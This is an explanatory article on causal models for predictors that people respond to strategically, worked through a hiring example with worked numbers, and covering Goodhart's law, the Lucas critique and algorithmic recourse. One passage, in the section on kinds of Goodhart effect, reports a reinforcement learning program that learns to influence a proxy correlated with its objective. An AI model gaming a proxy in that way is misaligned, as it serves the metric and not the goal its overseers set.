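# Causal inference for predictors that stay valid when people respond to them

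## Predictors, people who respond, and Pearl's causal models

A predictor is a function that takes measured facts about a person (the features) and returns a guess at something nobody has observed yet (the outcome). Banks use predictors to guess who will repay a loan, and employers use them to sort job applications. Developers usually build predictors by supervised learning, in which an algorithm takes past cases with recorded features and outcomes and searches for the function whose guesses come closest to those outcomes. They then test the function on past cases not used in the search. A low error on these cases is good evidence of a low error on new people, provided the new people come from the same distribution as the old, meaning that each combination of features and outcome is about as common as before. The same condition applies to standard statistics in general, which works well,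 as the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), "so long as experimental conditions remain the same".

People can break the condition just by reacting to the predictor. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) describes a software company that filters job applicants with a predictor. One of its features is the applicant's open-source contributions, meaning code written for free public projects. Some applicants find this out and polish their résumés or put more of their energy into public code, so the applicants no longer resemble the people in the training data. Whether the predictor still works depends on whether writing public code makes someone a better engineer or better engineers merely write more of it, and the training data may not show which is true.

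The causal approach to this problem treats people's responses as interventions, which are changes made to some variables from outside that leave the processes generating the other variables unchanged. It then builds the predictor from features whose relation to the outcome stays the same under those interventions. Both steps need a precise mathematical definition of an intervention, which Pearl's structural causal models provide.

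### Equations with a direction

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as consisting of the variables the model explains, background variables it leaves unexplained, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The background variables act as random noise and represent the influences on a person that the modeller left out.

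Miller and colleagues use a model with three equations that fits the hiring story well once the letters have names:

- X := U_X (practice)
- Y := X + U_Y (engineering skill)
- Z := Y + U_Z (open-source contributions)

The noises U_X, U_Y and U_Z are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero is therefore the average on every scale, and a negative number means below average. Skill is the outcome the employer wants to predict. A person's skill is her practice plus everything else that affects skill, such as talent or good teachers. Her contributions are her skill plus everything else that leads people to publish code, such as free evenings.

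The sign := marks a direction that an ordinary equals sign lacks. In Pearl's example, a disease x and a symptom y are related by y = βx + u. This equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom produced the disease. The geneticist Sewall Wright, who wrote equations of this sort in the 1920s, added a diagram with arrows to rule out that reading. The diagram has an arrow from A to B whenever A appears in the equation for B, so the hiring model gives X → Y → Z. Practice is a parent of skill, and contributions are a child of skill. Contributions are also a descendant of practice, since a chain of arrows leads from practice to contributions, but practice is not their parent. "Parent" means direct cause, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) adds that directness is relative to the list of variables. If "mastery of tools" were added to the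 model between practice and skill, practice might no longer be a parent of skill, even though nothing in the world had changed.

Most of the assumptions in such a graph are expressed by leaving arrows out. Pearl counts seven assumptions in a three-variable chain of this shape. Four are missing arrows, such as the one that would run from contributions back to skill. The other three, one for each pair of variables, are that the pair has no hidden confounder, an unmeasured variable that influences both. Free time would be a hidden confounder if it raised both practice and contributions. Graphs show a hidden confounder as a double-headed arrow, often dashed.

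A dice game from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how a hidden common cause can make two variables informative about each other. Someone rolls two dice and records only their sum and their difference. The difference is zero one time in six, but if the sum is 2, the difference must be zero, because both dice show a one. If the person instead writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, the difference is still zero one time in six. The sum and difference are informative about each other only because both come from the dice, which are not in the record.

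### Seeing and doing

The lie about the dice is an intervention. Intervening on a variable replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a gas grill on which the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Someone who pours kerosene on the grill and lights it has set the flame by other means. The meat cooks according to the new flame, but the gas level stays the same, because the effects of an intervention travel only down the arrows, from cause to effect. In a randomised drug trial, a coin flip likewise replaces the reasons people ordinarily take the drug.

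In the hiring model, seeing that somebody has 3 units of contributions leads to a different expectation about her skill than setting her contributions to 3 does.

In the seeing case, the employer picks out the applicants with Z = 3 and computes their average skill, written E[Y | Z = 3]. Substituting the equations gives Z = U_X + U_Y + U_Z. The three noises are independent and identically distributed, and they add up to 3 in this group, so by symmetry each averages 1. Skill is U_X + U_Y, so E[Y | Z = 3] = 1 + 1 = 2. The regression formula gives the same answer. The covariance of Y and Z is 2 and the variance of Z is 3, so the best guess at skill is (2/3)Z, which is 2 when Z = 3.

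To model the intervention do(Z = 3), we replace the third equation with Z := 3 and keep the other two. Skill is still U_X + U_Y, but we now average over the whole population instead of a selected group. Both noises average 0, so E[Y | do(Z = 3)] = 0. If everyone arrives with exactly 3 units of public code because a website told them to, their average skill is still 0, but a predictor trained on the earlier data would still predict 2 for each of them.

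Practice behaves differently. Applicants who happen to have X = 3 have an average skill of 3, and if some scheme made everybody practise to that level, average skill would also be 3. The reason is visible in the joint distribution of the three variables, which is a product with one factor per equation:

P(x, y, z) = P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y)

An intervention deletes the factor for the variable it sets. Setting contributions deletes P(z | y), and setting practice deletes P(x). Neither changes P(y | x), the relation between practice and skill, so a predictor that is based on this relation keeps its accuracy at each level of practice under both kinds of response. This is what it means for a feature's relation to the outcome to "survive". The relation would not survive a new teaching method that made an hour of practice as effective as two, because that would change the equation for skill itself.

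Real applicants usually add to what they already have rather than set a feature to a fixed number. Miller and colleagues' definition covers this, since they count any modification of the structural equations as an intervention and give setting a constant only as an example. If every applicant adds two units of public code, the equation for public code becomes Z := Y + U_Z + 2, and the equations for practice and skill don't change.

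### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association concerns what one observation implies about another, such as what a symptom implies about a disease. Intervention concerns the result of an action, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case under different conditions, given what did happen, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the last two by time, since interventional questions are typically about the future and counterfactual ones about past events. Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning at the level of association.

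Conclusions about the same model can differ sharply between levels. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. High blood pressure occurs only in resistant patients, and doctors mostly give a drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Of the patients who take it, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't, so the drug looks excellent. But 25 percent of all patients would survive if everybody took it, compared with 40 percent if nobody did. At the counterfactual level, only about 2 percent of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived had they taken the drug, which means the doctors were choosing well.

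Computing a counterfactual takes one more step than computing an intervention, because we must first infer the noise values from what we observed. Suppose an engineer has practice 1, skill 2 and contributions 3. The equations then imply that her noise values U_X, U_Y and U_Z all equal 1. We keep those values, change an equation, and solve again. If she had practised 2 units, her skill would have been 3 and her contributions 4. If she had instead pushed her contributions to 5 by publishing trivial code, her skill would have stayed at 2.

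An employer who sees only Z = 3 can do the same with averages. An applicant from that group who raises her contributions to 5 still has an expected skill of 2. Regression gives 10/3 for Z = 5, and do(Z = 5) gives 0 because it averages over everyone, including people who started with hardly any contributions. Miller and colleagues model responses to a predictor counterfactually, as in this example, because people choose how to change based on the features they already have.

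Some researchers reject counterfactuals because no experiment can go back and give a dead patient a different treatment. *Causal Inference* (2025) describes a decision-theoretic approach that defines causation through decisions, observations and consequences, without counterfactuals. The gap between 2 and 0 in the hiring model doesn't require counterfactuals either. It involves only interventions, so an employer could in principle measure it with an experiment.

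### Reading independence from a graph

Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them gives no further information about the other. A reader can find many of these independences in a causal graph without any calculation, by checking the paths between variables. A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on a path is a collider if the path's arrows on both sides point into it.

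Knowing a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path, unless that variable is a collider. A collider blocks the path by itself, and knowing the collider or one of its descendants opens it. If the known variables block every path between A and B, a condition called d-separation, then A and B are independent given those variables. This holds whatever the equations look like, as long as the noises are independent.

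In the chain X → Y → Z, skill is the middle variable and not a collider, so an employer who could measure it directly would learn nothing more about an applicant's practice by counting her contributions. Holding a common cause fixed has a similar effect. If free time raises both practice and contributions, the part of their correlation due to free time disappears among people with equal free time.

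Colliders are less intuitive. Pearl's example is a pair of coin tosses, which are independent until a witness reports that at least one came up tails. After that, a head on one coin implies a tail on the other. In the hiring model, skill is a collider between practice and U_Y, which can stand for talent. Practice and talent are unrelated in the population, but among people of equal skill, those who practised less must have more talent, and the correlation is exactly −1. Contributions are a descendant of skill, so selecting people with equal contributions has a similar but weaker effect, with a correlation of −1/2. An employer who interviews only applicants with a certain amount of public code will find that those who practised more seem less talented, purely because of the selection.

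Data can refute a causal graph mainly by violating these independences. If practice and contributions remained correlated among people of equal skill, the chain would be wrong. But a graph can pass this test and still be wrong, because different graphs can imply the same independences. X → Y → Z, its reversal X ← Y ← Z, and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply only that X and Z are independent given Y. The rule also doesn't guarantee that any variables are dependent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, two causal routes between a pair of variables can cancel exactly. Ruling out such coincidences requires a further assumption, called faithfulness.

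### What identification means

Identification means showing that the available data and stated assumptions determine the value of a causal quantity. In Pearl's formal definition, a quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of data also give the same value for the quantity. To show that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two such models that give different values for it.

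For the effect of contributions on skill, such a pair is easy to write down. Keep the hiring model as one member. For the other, reverse the arrows:

- Z := V_Z, with variance 3
- Y := (2/3)Z + V_Y, with noise variance 2/3
- X := (1/2)Y + V_X, with noise variance 1/2

The three noise terms are again independent and normal with mean zero. In this second world, people learn engineering by publishing code, and skilled engineers then practise more. Practice, skill and contributions have exactly the same joint distribution as before, so an employer could not tell from any number of records which world she lives in. Yet E[Y | do(Z = 3)] is 0 in the original model and 2 in the reversed one. This quantity therefore cannot be identified from the data alone, but it can be if we also assume that the arrows run from practice to skill to contributions and that there are no hidden confounders.

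Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every structural causal model, there is another that has the same associations but gives a different result for some intervention. Similarly, for almost every model, there is another that gives the same results for all interventions but a different answer to some counterfactual. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. Learning the effects of actions therefore requires experiments or causal assumptions, however large the dataset.

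When the graph is known and nothing is confounded, the product formula above identifies the effect of every intervention. Hidden confounders take that guarantee away even if all the arrows are right. Suppose skill follows Y := βX + U_Y, where β is the true effect of practice, and allow U_X and U_Y to be correlated because ambition, say, feeds both. With the variance of practice at 1, Pearl's formula for the covariance is

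Cov(X, Y) = β + Cov(U_X, U_Y)

The employer's records show a covariance of 1 between practice and skill. That fits both β = 1 with no confounding, as in the original model, and β = 0 with a noise covariance of 1, in which case practice has no effect on skill and the two are only correlated. Records of contributions don't help, because contributions depend on skill in the same way in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the employer would have to change how much some people practise and see what happens to their skill, or assume something about the causes that practice and skill share.

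## Why a predictor built on correlations fails when its inputs are changed

An employer who cannot tell which causal story is true can still build a predictor, because regression needs only the joint distribution. In the hiring model, public code contributions Z exceed practice X by U_Y + U_Z, where U_Y is the part of skill that practice doesn't account for. The two noises each have variance 1, so on average U_Y makes up half of the gap, and the best guess at skill is X + (Z − X)/2, or (X + Z)/2. This guess is off by (U_Y − U_Z)/2, which gives a mean squared error of 1/2. A guess from practice alone is off by U_Y, which gives an error of 1. Including contributions halves the error, so a predictor that uses them would do better in any ordinary test on past applicants.

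Suppose applicants learn about the filter and each publishes d extra units of trivial code. Nobody's skill changes, but every prediction rises by d/2, and the error becomes 1/2 + d²/4. At d = 2, for example, the error is 1.5. If d is more than about 1.41, the error is above 1, and the employer would have done better to ignore public code.

The same predictor would stay accurate under the same response in the reversed model, where people learn engineering by publishing code. There, d extra units of code raise skill by 2d/3 and practice by d/3, so the prediction rises by (d/3 + d)/2 = 2d/3, the same amount as skill. Whether the predictor fails therefore depends only on the direction of the arrows, which the training data don't reveal.

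In the original model, if an applicant practises 2 units more, her skill rises by 2, her contributions rise by 2 because skill feeds into them, and the prediction rises by (2 + 2)/2 = 2. The error stays at 1/2 however much each person practises, but only because practice is one of the inputs. A predictor that used contributions alone, (2/3)Z, would raise its prediction by only 4/3 for the same gain in skill. The input must also be actual practice rather than reported hours, which applicants can inflate without learning anything.

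### What retraining repairs

The obvious remedy is to refit the predictor once the skill of some new applicants is known. If everyone added 2 units of code, the new regression subtracts 1 from every prediction, and the error returns to 1/2. An employer who selects the top tenth of applicants by rank doesn't need to refit, because a shift common to everyone doesn't change the ranking.

In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) derive this kind of correction in advance, for a decision-maker who has clean training data and knows what manipulation costs. Suppose adding *a* units of code costs an applicant (*c*/2)*a*². Each unit raises her prediction by 1/2, so she stops when the cost of one more unit, *ca*, reaches 1/2. With *c* = 1/4, everyone adds 2 units, which raises each prediction by 1, so the decision-maker can lower the intercept by 1 before anyone applies.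 If the cost depends on the percentage change instead, people inflate their features in proportion, and the decision-maker lowers the slopes.

The new intercept restores accuracy, but the applicants' spending is still wasted. In this example, each applicant spends 0.5 to gain 1 point that the intercept then subtracts, and anyone who stopped would fall 1 point behind the rest.

People who can pad easily will add more than others. Suppose the added amount is normally distributed with mean zero and variance s², independent of everything else. (Any other mean would just add the common shift again.) The old predictor's error is then 1/2 + s²/4. After retraining, the gap between contributions and practice has variance 2 + s², and skill still accounts for only 1 of that, so the regression multiplies the gap by 1/(2 + s²) instead of 1/2. The new error is (1 + s²)/(2 + s²). For s² = 4, retraining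 cuts the error from 1.5 to 0.83, and the new predictor is (5X + Z)/6.

| Response | Original predictor | After retraining | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everyone adds 2 units of code | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Added code varies, with variance 4 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Everyone practises 2 units more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Uniform and uneven padding do the same damage at first, but retraining fully repairs only the damage from uniform padding. With uneven padding, two applicants with identical records may have padded by different amounts, and neither different weights nor more data can show which one padded more. If the amount depended only on practice, the regression could estimate it and subtract it, so the damage that remains after retraining comes from differences between people that the features don't explain. Hennessy and Goodhart point to a similar result by Frankel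 and Kartik, in which such differences prevent the decision-maker from eliminating the bias.

Still, the retrained error never exceeds 1, so in this model an employer who retrains does at least as well with public code as without it. This is an argument for keeping a feature that people can game.

The argument weakens if outcomes arrive slowly, as with loans that take years to go bad. The new weights also change what people do. With the quadratic cost, an applicant's padding is proportional to the weight on contributions, so cutting the weight from 1/2 to 1/6 cuts everyone's padding to a third and its variance from 4 to 4/9. The best weight is now about 0.41, so the employer has to retrain again, and the process may or may not settle.

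### Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell

Economists met this problem in the 1970s, when central banks tried to control inflation by steering the quantity of money. Goodhart recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that there were several ways to measure money, and each country tended to pick the measure that had had the most stable relationship with national income. One Bank of England study had judged such relationships accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy", and Hacche soon re-examined that finding using newer data in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had targeted.

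Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that any pattern seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody starts using it as a means of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart meant his remark as a humorous aside and based it on limited observation, but some later evidence supports it. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports that Andersen compared developed economies and found that, in each country, the targeted measure of the money supply behaved differently from the untargeted ones.

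In the 1970s, forecasters predicted the effects of a policy by fitting equations to past data and changing the policy variable in them. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas objected that these equations summarise decisions that depend partly on what people expect policy to be, so a new policy changes the equations.

One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of high inflation to accompany high employment and output. In Lucas's model, suppliers see the price of their own good but not the general price level. When prices rise more than they expected, they mistake part of the rise for extra demand for their own good and produce more. With k for the strength of this reaction,

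output − trend = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 1/2 and inflation has averaged 2 percent. In the records, years with 4 percent inflation have output 1 percent above trend. A government that tries to raise output by holding inflation at 4 percent gets no lasting increase, because suppliers come to expect 4 percent.

Lucas also discussed the equivalent of retraining, in which forecasters adjusted their intercepts after a run of errors. He granted that this kept short-term forecasts good. But the adjusted curve has the same slope, so it still predicts that more inflation will raise output. Good forecasts after refitting therefore don't show what the next policy will do. The employer's retrained predictor has the same limitation, since (5X + Z)/6 fits the padding that a weight of 1/2 provoked. Lucas proposed estimating how behaviour varies with the policy. This requires people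 to understand the policy, so he argued that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond have to take them "into their confidence".

The psychologist Donald Campbell, who came to the subject from evaluating social programmes, argued in a 1970s paper (reprinted in a journal as Campbell, 2011) that using a number for decisions creates pressure to corrupt it and distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. When some American police departments faced pressure over the share of crimes they solved, burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, many of which they probably hadn't committed. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell called this evidence "predominantly anecdotal", though he took it seriously.

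Suppose also that, in the hiring example, each unit of trivial code takes away half a unit of an applicant's practice. If everyone adds 2 units, average skill falls by 1. The predictor's error is still 1.5, because the prediction is still 1 point too high. An employer who monitored only the error would not notice that the filter was making applicants worse engineers.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

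People now use "Goodhart's law" for failures with quite different mechanisms. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four that can arise when a decision-maker pursues a goal using an imperfect metric. Choosing features for their causal role helps with only some of them.

A regressional effect can occur even if nobody responds to the predictor. Selecting for a high metric also selects for the metric's errors, which is why applicants with 3 units of contributions have an average skill of only 2. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. Dropping informative features makes the effect worse. If the employer hires the top tenth and nobody games the predictor, average skill among the hired is about 2.15 with the full predictor and 1.75 with practice alone, compared with 2.48 if she could see skill itself. Regression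 may also account for part of Goodhart's original observation, since a central bank that picks the most stable-looking relationship has probably picked one that looked stable partly by chance. This would explain why the chosen relationship deteriorated more than the others, but not why it should end up worse than they did.

Extremal effects arise when selection pushes the metric into a range where the learned relationship no longer holds. The fitted curve may have been an approximation that worked only for ordinary cases, or the relationship between metric and goal may itself change. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so a given reading no longer corresponds to the same amount of damage. Extremal effects can also occur with causal features. If the employer fitted a straight line to people who practise up to twenty hours a week, the line may be badly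 wrong at sixty hours, even though the true relation between practice and skill has not changed.

Causal effects come from intervening. Manheim and Garrabrant list three places where the intervention can fall:

- on a cause that the metric and the goal share, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skills and two tests become less informative about each other;
- on a variable that lies between the goal and the metric;
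- on the metric itself, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.

Choosing features that cause the outcome addresses this type of failure directly. Software, like people, can make this mistake. Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* describes a simple task in which a learning program can wrongly learn to influence a variable that correlates with its objective but doesn't reliably cause it. A method that can learn from data gathered under a different way of acting made this error, and one that learned from its own current actions did not.

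In an adversarial effect, someone with different goals causes the damage, through any of the mechanisms above. Manheim and Garrabrant give the perhaps apocryphal example of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Padding public code is similar, because the employer's filter gives applicants an incentive to raise the metric without serving the employer's goal. Removing contributions from the predictor removes the incentive to pad them, but an applicant can still lie about practice or retake a noisy skills test until she gets a high score by luck.

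In a post on the forum LessWrong, Mateusz traces all four kinds of Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of causal relationships. The misunderstanding can be about which variables affect which, the form of the dependence, or the distribution of the noise. On this view, a person who knew all three could work out the best action. That is true, but an employer who knows every equation in the hiring model and sees only X and Z still has an error of 1/2. Mateusz counts something as a Goodhart failure only if the decision-maker learns that she should have acted differently, so this employer's error doesn't qualify. Whether a regressional effect is avoidable therefore depends largely on what counts as a failure. Even in Mateusz's scheme, choosing the right features corrects only mistakes about which variables affect which.

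### Does causal structure weaken the law?

Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* (2025) that learning on a causal structure without being aware of it pulls the metric away from the goal. They distinguish a confounding factor, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure. Their result leaves open how much a learner gains by knowing the structure.

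The strength of Goodhart's law depends on how the metric's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy. They find only a very weak Goodhart's law when discrepancies are normally distributed. If extreme discrepancies are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores, and pushing the metric up harms the goal.

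Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to discrepancies that depend on the goal. They model optimisation as keeping only the cases where the metric exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. When all the variables are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the average goal keeps rising with m even though its correlation with the metric among the remaining cases shrinks to zero. They call this case benign. Their formula, applied to contributions as a metric for skill, gives an average skill of about (2/3)m above a high threshold, which matches the regression slope. In another example, extreme discrepancies are common and occur mostly where the goal is low, and the average goal falls towards its minimum as m rises.

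Both outcomes can occur in the hiring model without any change to its arrows. Suppose a few applicants, regardless of skill, run scripts that publish thousands of code contributions. The highest contribution counts then come almost entirely from scripts, so the average skill of applicants above a high enough threshold drops back to 0, the population average. If mainly weak engineers run the scripts, it drops below 0. The employer can avoid this by ignoring contributions, but rare, enormous errors in her records of practice would do the same harm to a predictor based on practice alone.

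## How a causal model separates gaming from improvement

In most of the examples so far, we assumed that applicants padded their records by an amount fixed in advance and that their skill stayed the same. Miller and colleagues instead use a model of how people choose to respond to a predictor to derive the response, and a structural causal model to derive its effect on the outcome.

### The best response and the outcome after it

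Suppose a person has features x, where x now stands for her whole list of features and not just for practice. She can take an action a that changes them to x + a. The predictor f then gives her f(x + a), and the change costs her c(a; x), which may depend on where she started. Her best response is the action that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

Here the benefit is the prediction itself, as when a higher score brings a better salary offer. Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, describes a common alternative in which people gain a fixed amount for passing a threshold. Most of this literature also assumes that people know the predictor exactly, which Podimata considers far from reality. Miller and colleagues' main results require only approximate best responses.

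A person's outcome after she responds is a counterfactual, based on what can be inferred about her noise values from her old features. Features she didn't act on still follow their own equations.

Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a predictor encourages as

I(f) = average outcome after everyone has responded − average outcome before

If I(f) is positive, the predictor encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. The setup is like a medical trial in which exposure to the predictor is the treatment.

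If an employer scores applicants only by their open-source contributions, and adding a units of code costs a²/2, everyone adds one unit. I(f) is 0 in the original hiring model, where contributions only reflect skill, and 2/3 in the reversed model, where publishing code builds skill.

### One predictor, three cost functions

According to Podimata, the field usually assumes that changing a causal feature is improvement and changing a non-causal one is gaming. This rule is about right for actions, since nobody becomes more skilled by changing something that has no effect on skill. But it does not extend to predictors, because a predictor based on non-causal features need not encourage gaming, as a counterexample from Miller and colleagues shows.

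It uses the three equations of the hiring model, and the predictor is simply f = Z, the applicant's contributions. An applicant can change her practice by a₁ and her contributions by a₂, at a cost of (1/2)aᵀCa, where C is a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix. Written out, this is

cost = ½(C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²)

C₁₁ sets how expensive it is to change practice, C₂₂ does the same for contributions, and C₁₂ describes how the two interact. Every change costs something (C is positive definite), and the determinant C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² equals 1, which only fixes the scale. The applicant gains a₂ from her action. Setting the derivatives of gain minus cost to zero gives

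C₁₁a₁ + C₁₂a₂ = 0
C₁₂a₁ + C₂₂a₂ = 1

The solution is a₁ = −C₁₂ and a₂ = C₁₁. Skill changes by the same amount as practice, so I(f) = −C₁₂, and the predictor makes people better engineers only if the cost term C₁₂ is negative.

| Costs | Change in practice | Change in contributions | Change in skill, I(f) | Squared error (1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁ = 2, C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = −1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 2 |
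| C₁₁ = 2, C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = +1 | −1 | +2 | −1 | 10 |
| Identity matrix | 0 | +1 | 0 | 2 |

With C₁₂ = −1, publishing two more units of code costs an applicant 2 if she changes nothing else, but only 1 if she also practises one unit more. Economists call this complementarity. It arises, for example, if her cost is half the square of her extra practice plus half the square of the trivial code she adds, and practice raises contributions through skill as usual. Rewriting that cost in terms of the total changes in practice and contributions gives this matrix. Her best response is one unit of practice and one unit of trivial code, so her contributions rise by two.

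With C₁₂ = +1, practice and publishing compete, perhaps for the same free evenings. The easiest way to publish two more units is now to practise one unit less, so the employer's filter makes applicants worse engineers. With the identity matrix, doing more of one activity doesn't make the other harder or easier, so applicants publish more without changing how much they practise.

The error is the same whether applicants improve or only game the predictor, because in both cases the prediction rises one unit more than skill does.

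A predictor that rewards practice instead of contributions would raise skill by C₂₂, which is always positive. But the increase is guaranteed only because practice is the only cause in the model. Suppose skill also depends on time with a mentor, three times as strongly as on practice, and the two compete for time with the same costs as in the table's second row. A predictor that rewards only practice then leads people to practise one unit more and spend one unit less with a mentor, which lowers their skill by 2. So to know what rewarding a cause will encourage, the decision-maker also has to know what people can easily change and what they will give up to change it.

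A system designed to prevent gaming can fail if its designer misjudges people's costs. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a system that promotes and relegates people between levels. The system produces no gaming if the designer knows everyone's costs. If the designer underestimates the cost of honest improvement by 30 percent, people can't reach the thresholds through honest effort, and 99 percent of the behaviour becomes gaming. Overestimating the cost of gaming by up to 30 percent does much less harm, because there is still no gaming and the designer loses at most 12 percent of the system's value.

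### What counts as gaming

Miller and colleagues informally describe gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not the outcome. Under their broader formal definition, every predictor with I(f) of zero or less encourages gaming. This includes the predictor that made applicants worse engineers, which seems like a different problem from padding. It also includes a filter that gives everyone the same score, where I(f) is 0 because nobody has a reason to respond.

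Because I(f) is an average, it can hide what happens to individuals. If half the applicants have C₁₂ = −1 and half have C₁₂ = +1, half become better engineers, half become worse, and I(f) is 0. Miller and colleagues also define a version of I(f) for people who share features, but this helps only if people's C₁₂ can be inferred from their features.

Another of their examples has a cause that nobody can use to raise the average outcome. The outcome is Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and averages zero. Suppose ε is +1 for half the people and −1 for the rest. Moving X from 1 to 2 then raises the outcome by 1 for the first half and lowers it by 1 for the rest, so the average does not change. X causes Y, but every predictor that gets people to change X counts as encouraging gaming.

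I think these are mostly defects of the label and not of the quantity.

I(f) still measures how far average skill moves, and a decision-maker can report it without labeling any response as gaming. However, it leaves out what people spend on their responses, which is 1 per applicant in the table's first row. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) examines the separate question of whether people are better off overall.

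Calling an action "gaming" also implies a moral judgment. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the word usually describes behavior that is bad from the system operator's point of view. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise some control over a decision rule. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, add that gaming may be justified when the predictor's task is itself morally questionable. A causal model can establish that an action didn't raise the outcome, but not that the person should have refrained from it.

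### Changes through unobserved routes

A student can raise an exam score by studying or by paying an impostor to sit the exam. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, argue that it is sometimes meaningless to ask whether a feature like this score is causal. In most real cases, they write, people can change an observed feature only by changing something unobserved that affects it, and that change may or may not affect the outcome too.

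Their own model drops the labels and has unqualified people choose between manipulating and improving. Improvement succeeds with probability q, and the decision-maker catches manipulation with probability ε. Someone who manipulates gets a score drawn from the scores of qualified people, as with a hired impostor. Let p be the chance that a qualified person passes, and r the chance that someone passes after trying to improve and failing. If passing is worth 1, a person manipulates when

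(1 − q)(p − r) − εp > cost of manipulating − cost of improving

The first term is the advantage of posing as qualified over making an effort that might fail, and the second is the risk of getting caught. With p = 0.8, r = 0.3, q = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the left side is 0.17, so a student cheats even if cheating costs somewhat more than studying. If ε, the chance of detection, rises to 0.4, the left side is −0.07, and she cheats only if cheating costs less than studying. Xie and colleagues prove that when q + ε is at least 1, raising the pass mark always makes manipulation more likely.

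The objection works against sorting observed features into causal and non-causal. It is weaker against Miller and colleagues' definition of improvement, which depends on what people do and not on the predictor's inputs. In their example, people change how much they practice even though practice is not an input. One can add studying and cheating to the graph as separate variables, with arrows from both into the score but only from studying into ability. In practice, however, the decision-maker then needs to know how much effort or money these actions take and what effects they have, though nobody records the actions.

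*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) includes a model that labels actions as improvement or gaming. The model is a graph whose edges connect people to the decision-maker's criteria, with blue edges for genuine improvements and red edges for gaming. Because the labels apply to edges, one criterion can have edges of both colours. Using the model requires knowing which colour each edge should be.

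Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, object that this kind of domain knowledge is often unavailable. They assume instead that the relation between features and outcome in the original data still holds after people change their features. In the hiring model, the best guess at skill is (X + Z)/2, so their assumption implies that each unit of trivial code makes an applicant half a unit more skilled. Whether that is true depends on whether people learn by publishing or only display skill they already have. Shrivastava and colleagues consider the assumption most justified when features are skill investments or substantive credentials "rather than mere signals", but telling these apart requires a causal judgement. Miller and colleagues prove more generally that any method for finding predictors that encourage improvement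 must also solve a causal discovery problem.

### Advice to rejected applicants

The distinction between gaming and improvement is directly useful in algorithmic recourse, where a decision-maker tells rejected people what to change. She doesn't have to guess how they will respond, because she recommends the response.

Suppose the employer accepts anyone whose predicted skill, (X + Z)/2, is at least 0, and rejects an applicant with practice −1 and contributions −1. A counterfactual explanation is the set of feature values that would have led to acceptance and takes the least effort to reach. If publishing code takes little effort, the advice is to publish two more units of it. Her predicted skill is then 0, but her expected skill is still −1.

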